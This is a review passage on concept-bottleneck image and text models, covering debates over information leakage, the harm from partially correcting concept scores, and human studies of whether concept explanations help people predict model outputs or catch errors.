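The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. Across the sets of artificial images, it correlated at more than 0.9 with the concept layer's errors on the new images. That makes it an easily computed warning sign for anyone borrowing concept examples, although a correlation found on coloured shapes may not hold for medical images.

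Their check for machine-made labels is harder to use because it requires the true labels to measure how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the backbone's activations. By this measure, Grounding DINO was slightly better than CLIP (0.142 compared with 0.152), even though the fixed rule scored 4% with Grounding DINO's labels and 54% with CLIP's.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, if "scales" is missing from a model's list, the model can't reliably recognise reptiles unless it gets that information through leakage.

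Parisini and colleagues use the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode that information in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

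Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this kind of leakage is harmful, but thinks that models can keep the extra information out of the way. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with a separate side channel $Z$, they are

$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \hat C_i \mid Z, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat C_{-i}$ means all the predicted concepts except the $i$th. Under the condition on the left, sufficiency, the side channel holds everything about the label that the concepts leave out. The condition on the right, localisation, requires what a concept reveals about the label to stay in that concept's own score. In the cancer example, the spread would go into $Z$ and the grade would remain just a grade.

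An additional loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, measures the prediction error after every labelled concept is set to its true value. Minimizing it encourages the last layer to respond correctly to true concept values and the side channel to supply the remaining information.

He tested it on birds with only 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units. The model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same concepts. It detected the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and its accuracy rose when he corrected them. Several other leaky designs had barely responded to corrections on this task, but they too responded once trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$.

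He also compared the units with the largest weights in each model. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights in the leaky model belonged to the same concepts as in the bottleneck without leakage. Two such bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the leaky model less interpretable if it weighs the concepts in nearly the same way.

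The five largest weights don't show how much of the prediction the concepts account for. If the other 500 units each add 0.02 to a score, together they contribute 10, twice as much as five concepts that contribute 1 each. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, the comparison doesn't measure coverage.

In reply to a related complaint, Espinosa Zarlenga says that a partial explanation is still useful, which is fair, and that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. The second claim confuses the prediction with the right answer. The concepts in a linear bottleneck without leakage fully explain its prediction, even if that prediction is wrong because "scales" is missing. The leaky model is more accurate, but its concepts explain only part of its answer. A birdwatcher would probably prefer the extra 26 points of accuracy, while someone checking whether an applicant's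 gender affected a decision needs the full explanation.

### When correcting some concepts makes things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss trains for the case in which someone corrects every concept, but in practice a radiologist might correct two out of a hundred. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

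Correcting a concept score can make a model's prediction worse, even when the new score is right. Suppose a model grades x-rays by adding a score for bone spurs to a score for joint narrowing. It scores bone spurs at 1 when the true value is 2, and narrowing at 2 when the true value is 1. The errors cancel, so the grade of 3 is right. If a radiologist corrects only the bone spur score, the grade is 4 until they correct the narrowing score too. A side channel can cause the same problem. If it has learned to add 1 to the grade on blurred images because the model underrates bone spurs there, correcting the bone spur score adds that point a second time.

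Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting rise in average prediction error. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The theorem weakens the idea of benign leakage less than it seems to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that his conditions describe where information is stored and that the last layer can still misuse it.

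Their experiments show that the problem also occurs in trained models. On artificial data with five labelled concepts, they tried all 120 orders in which someone could correct the concepts. In models without special training, 84% of the orders raised the prediction error above its initial level at some point.

For birds, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts, trained models with a side channel on each, and then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, even correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error by 0.0198. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 reduced it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful point on the way. Corrections did more harm when the list of concepts left out more of what the task required.

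Their remedy adds a penalty whenever correcting one more concept $i$ increases the error $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max\bigl(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\bigr)$$

Training draws a random set $S$ and a random next concept each time. The penalty adjusts only the last layer and the side channel, so the model can't lower it by changing its concept predictions. Together with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, the penalty reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

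The figure of 91.2% counts any increase in the average error, however small. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ and 0.0004 with both losses. If the error is the usual one for classifiers, an increase of 0.0054 means that the probability of the right species typically fell by about half a percent of its value, so few predictions would change. But these are averages over many photographs. The harm in a single case could be much larger, and a doctor who corrects one concept can't tell when that happens.

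These results weaken the case that leakage is a problem, but they don't refute it. A leaky model can be accurate and respond well to a full set of corrections, yet individual corrections may still be unsafe. Removing leakage wouldn't be enough to make them safe, because the two errors in the x-ray example cancel without any leakage.

### Models with several levels of concepts

All of these studies tested flat lists of concepts, so they provide no direct evidence about models with coarse and fine levels. The closest results come from Hill and colleagues, who found that correcting some of the finer concepts in a Deep-HiCEM reduced its accuracy. They suspected errors in the discovered labels, which would mean that wrong concepts caused the drop more than leakage did, but they didn't measure the two separately.

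The leakage measures would work on such a model if true labels existed for every level. "Apple" and "fruit" should share information, so the formula for leakage between concepts subtracts the information their true values share. But a model that discovers its own sub-concepts usually has no true labels for them. The artificial kitchen images do have these labels, so researchers could measure leakage there.

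Partial corrections also need testing at several levels. Someone who confirms "apple" but leaves "fruit" at a low probability has made the kind of partial correction that Verghese and colleagues studied. Passing the correction up to "fruit" avoids that conflict, but an error in a neighbouring concept such as "pear" could remain.

Removing leakage may be harder to reconcile with this design. A Deep-HiCEM gets its concept of "apple" from the vector for "fruit", so that vector must contain more information than whether the image shows fruit. If a penalty like that of Almudévar and colleagues made every image of fruit produce the same vector, the model could not use it to distinguish apples from other fruit.

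## Studies with people

An explanation with accurate concepts helps only if the person reading it uses the model better. Studies with people measure three things, though papers often call all of them "interpretability". Some measure whether people like an explanation, for example whether they find it clear or trustworthy. Others measure whether people can use it to predict the model's output, and a few measure whether people notice when the model is wrong.

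Suppose a classifier mistakes a sparrow for a finch and lists "thick beak" and "streaked breast" as its reasons. A reader could rate that list five out of five for clarity and still accept the wrong answer. The rating would measure only plausibility. A study's results bear on use only if they show how well people predict the model's behaviour, which matters for deciding where to deploy it, or how well they notice its errors, which matters for acting on its answers.

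### HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 50 participants in each and 950 in total. It compared Grad-CAM heat maps of a standard network with BagNet's built-in heat maps and the prototypes of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree sends an image down a decision tree by checking for a match with a prototype at each branch. The main studies used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

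In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference | Correct species picked, network right | Correct species picked, network wrong |
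|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% | not tested |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. A good explanation should lead people to believe right predictions much more often than wrong ones. ProtoPNet did this better than Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM was clearly ahead when participants chose among four species and the network was right. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM did hardly better than guessing. No method was therefore best overall in HIVE, and the study doesn't show whether prototypes help people find the right species after the network has made a mistake.

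Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even incorrect predictions, but the experiment doesn't quite show this because no group judged the predictions without explanations. They left this group out because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging. But people with no basis for judging may tend to call a prediction correct anyway, so the figures measure how often participants believed wrong predictions, not how much the explanations increased that belief.

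Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four species the network had chosen. BagNet adds up each species' heat map and chooses the species with the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red. They still got only 50% right when the network was correct and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 69% and 54% for Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method.

Among the prototype networks, ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's ratings of how similar two patches looked, and Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. ProtoPNet's displayed patches often miss the part they are meant to show, which probably contributed to the mismatch.

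*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, so participants didn't follow the process the network uses. The criticism is fair, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one species has ten prototypes with source images, heat maps, scores and weights, and pilot participants found the full ProtoTree overwhelming. It is also a weakness in an explanation if people can use it only after someone removes most of it.

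Participants were willing to give up a lot of accuracy for explanations, even though the explanations had helped them very little. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Concept layers as a decision aid

HIVE didn't include concept layers. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of them so far in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with data from 705 members of the public. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

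Participants received no support, the model's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could edit to see the prediction change. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Their average accuracy was:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
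| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80%. In both studies, people did better with concepts than with no support, but neither version of the concepts was significantly better overall than the model's answer alone. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. After Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, which was only just significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049).

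That exclusion weakens the result, because people who bother to edit concepts may be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so selection probably doesn't explain everything. Selection could still explain a gain this close to the threshold.

On emails the model had misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. This is direct evidence that a concept explanation can help people notice errors. The sparrow study found no significant effect of this kind. The averages imply that people without support were right on about 70% of the sparrows the model got wrong, while people who saw fixed concepts were right on only about 50%. That difference wasn't significant either, but it suggests that concepts helped with sparrows mainly because they led people to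 follow the model when it was right.

Bogani and colleagues recommend concept models for difficult tasks with clear, objective concepts, which fits the overall accuracy figures. But the benefit for noticing errors appeared in the familiar task, which had vaguer concepts. Perhaps people need some prior knowledge of a task to reject a bad explanation.

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones, but left most of the wrong ones unchanged. They changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the correct ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. With sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they edited something and 79% when they didn't, but with emails editing made no difference. Those who edited concepts also rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. Seeing a model's mistakes may reasonably reduce trust in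 it, so a low trust score isn't necessarily a bad result.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), also let people change concepts. According to Bogani and colleagues, members of the public played blackjack with a concept model's help, and editing concepts gave some benefit, particularly when the model was less accurate. Each condition had only 13 people, who had to use sliders to set concepts that could only be true or false.

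Results from six hand-checked concepts may not carry over to much longer lists. In *Clarity* (2026), which proposes a measure of how readable a concept model is, participants could see up to 70 concepts and judged from those alone whether a model was right. In one example from that paper, one way of limiting the concepts selected 20, of which 10 were correct, while another selected 54, of which 11 were correct. The longer list had one more correct concept and 33 more wrong ones.

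None of these concept studies included a post-hoc heat map, so they can't show whether built-in concepts help people more than post-hoc explanations do.

### Ratings of designs with several levels

Studies of multi-grained designs mostly measure whether people like the explanations. Rajagopal and colleagues asked 14 computer science graduate students to judge explanations of 50 film reviews. SelfExplain gave phrases from the review and from the training set. The alternatives were influence functions, a post-hoc method that looks for the training examples that affected a prediction, and a gradient map of the review's words. SelfExplain had a 32% advantage for adequately justifying the prediction and a 29% advantage for being understandable, and received the highest average trust score.

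The students never saw SelfExplain's local phrases or its training phrases on their own, so the ratings don't show that two levels of explanation are better than one. The students may have preferred phrases to single words, or preferred seeing more information.

Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a small prediction test. Three judges guessed the model's output for 16 reviews, with and without the explanation, and the explanation improved their performance by an average of 22%. The model had misclassified half of these reviews, so a judge who understood every review and assumed the model did too would be right only half the time. Any hint about the model's answer would help such a judge. SelfExplain's retrieved phrases, such as "empty theatres", can give that hint without showing why the model chose its answer. The test did not compare SelfExplain's explanations with those from another method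 or from a single-level version.

Xie and colleagues compared their hierarchical label-free model with the flat label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues by asking 50 people to rate explanations of 35 ImageNet photographs on a scale of 1 to 5. The hierarchical model averaged 3.39 for helping people understand the classification and 3.38 for seeming accurate, compared with 2.85 and 2.84 for the flat model. About half of the hierarchical model's ratings were a 4 or 5, compared with a third of the flat model's.

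People clearly preferred the hierarchical explanations. But the flat bottleneck is a separately trained model with its own concept layer, so the two models differed in more than the number of levels. Xie and colleagues could have added a single-level condition by hiding the coarse half of the explanation, since the fine classifier doesn't use it. The accuracy ratings measure only plausibility, because the raters couldn't tell whether the model had relied on a concept.

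Madsen and colleagues tested something different, which is whether people recognise the concepts in Steerling-8B's library. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most typical of the training passages tagged with it. They ranked each word $w$ for concept $c$ by

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "striker" makes up 0.2% of the words in football passages and 0.01% of words overall, its lift is 20. Nine people saw only these word lists, suggested a name for each, and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 and rejected 17% as incoherent or noisy.

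Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, and those by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged only 2.72 and 2.08, so the raters weren't accepting every name that sounded sensible.

This is decent evidence that the library's names fit the tagged text, though Madsen and colleagues warn that it doesn't validate every concept. The study didn't test Steerling's explanations, because nobody saw a model output, predicted one or looked for a mistake. It also had no condition with only one of Steerling's three explanations. The word lists came from the tagged training passages, so they don't show whether Steerling activates the "football" concept for the right reasons.

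The study in *FaCT* (2025) comes closer to isolating one level of explanation. In it, 38 people judged how interpretable concepts from early and late layers of a network seemed. Some saw only the images that activated a concept most strongly, while others also saw maps of the pixels responsible. This design keeps the model and the concept fixed and varies only the map. Researchers could also use it to test prediction or error detection.

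### Studies with doctors

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have given professionals both built-in concept explanations and post-hoc explanations for the same task and recorded their decisions.

The closest study is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 healthcare practitioners received AI advice on chest x-rays with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. With text alone, the practitioners relied on the advice too much, and adding the heat map reduced this. Unlike the ratings of SelfExplain and the hierarchical model, the study compares a combined explanation with each of its parts and looks at what people did. Although a written explanation isn't a concept layer, the result suggests that any explanation in fluent medical language, including a list of concepts, could make people rely too much on a model's advice.

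Explanations can improve doctors' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 51 dermatologists averaged 77.8% balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on each class) with AI predictions alone and 81.0% with explanations added. A smaller group improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. The gain did not clearly depend on experience. The study compared explanations with no explanations, so a heat map might have helped just as much.

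Dermatology experts also took part in the 2025 study of editable concepts. All of them could edit the concepts, and none saw only the model's answer or fixed concepts. As Bogani and colleagues point out, this makes it impossible to tell which part of the support made a difference. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype network with ten sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans. They measured trust, reliance and performance separately and found that clinicians varied in all three. With only ten people, an average could easily hide such differences.

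Other medical studies collected only opinions. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two radiologists agreed that the heat maps for each concept covered the right regions, which shows that the maps are plausible. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians preferred a box drawn around the finding together with a written report, which they rated above the other explanations for clarity, completeness, speed and applicability. They were also shown some false diagnoses, and half of them trusted these diagnoses across all the types of explanation.
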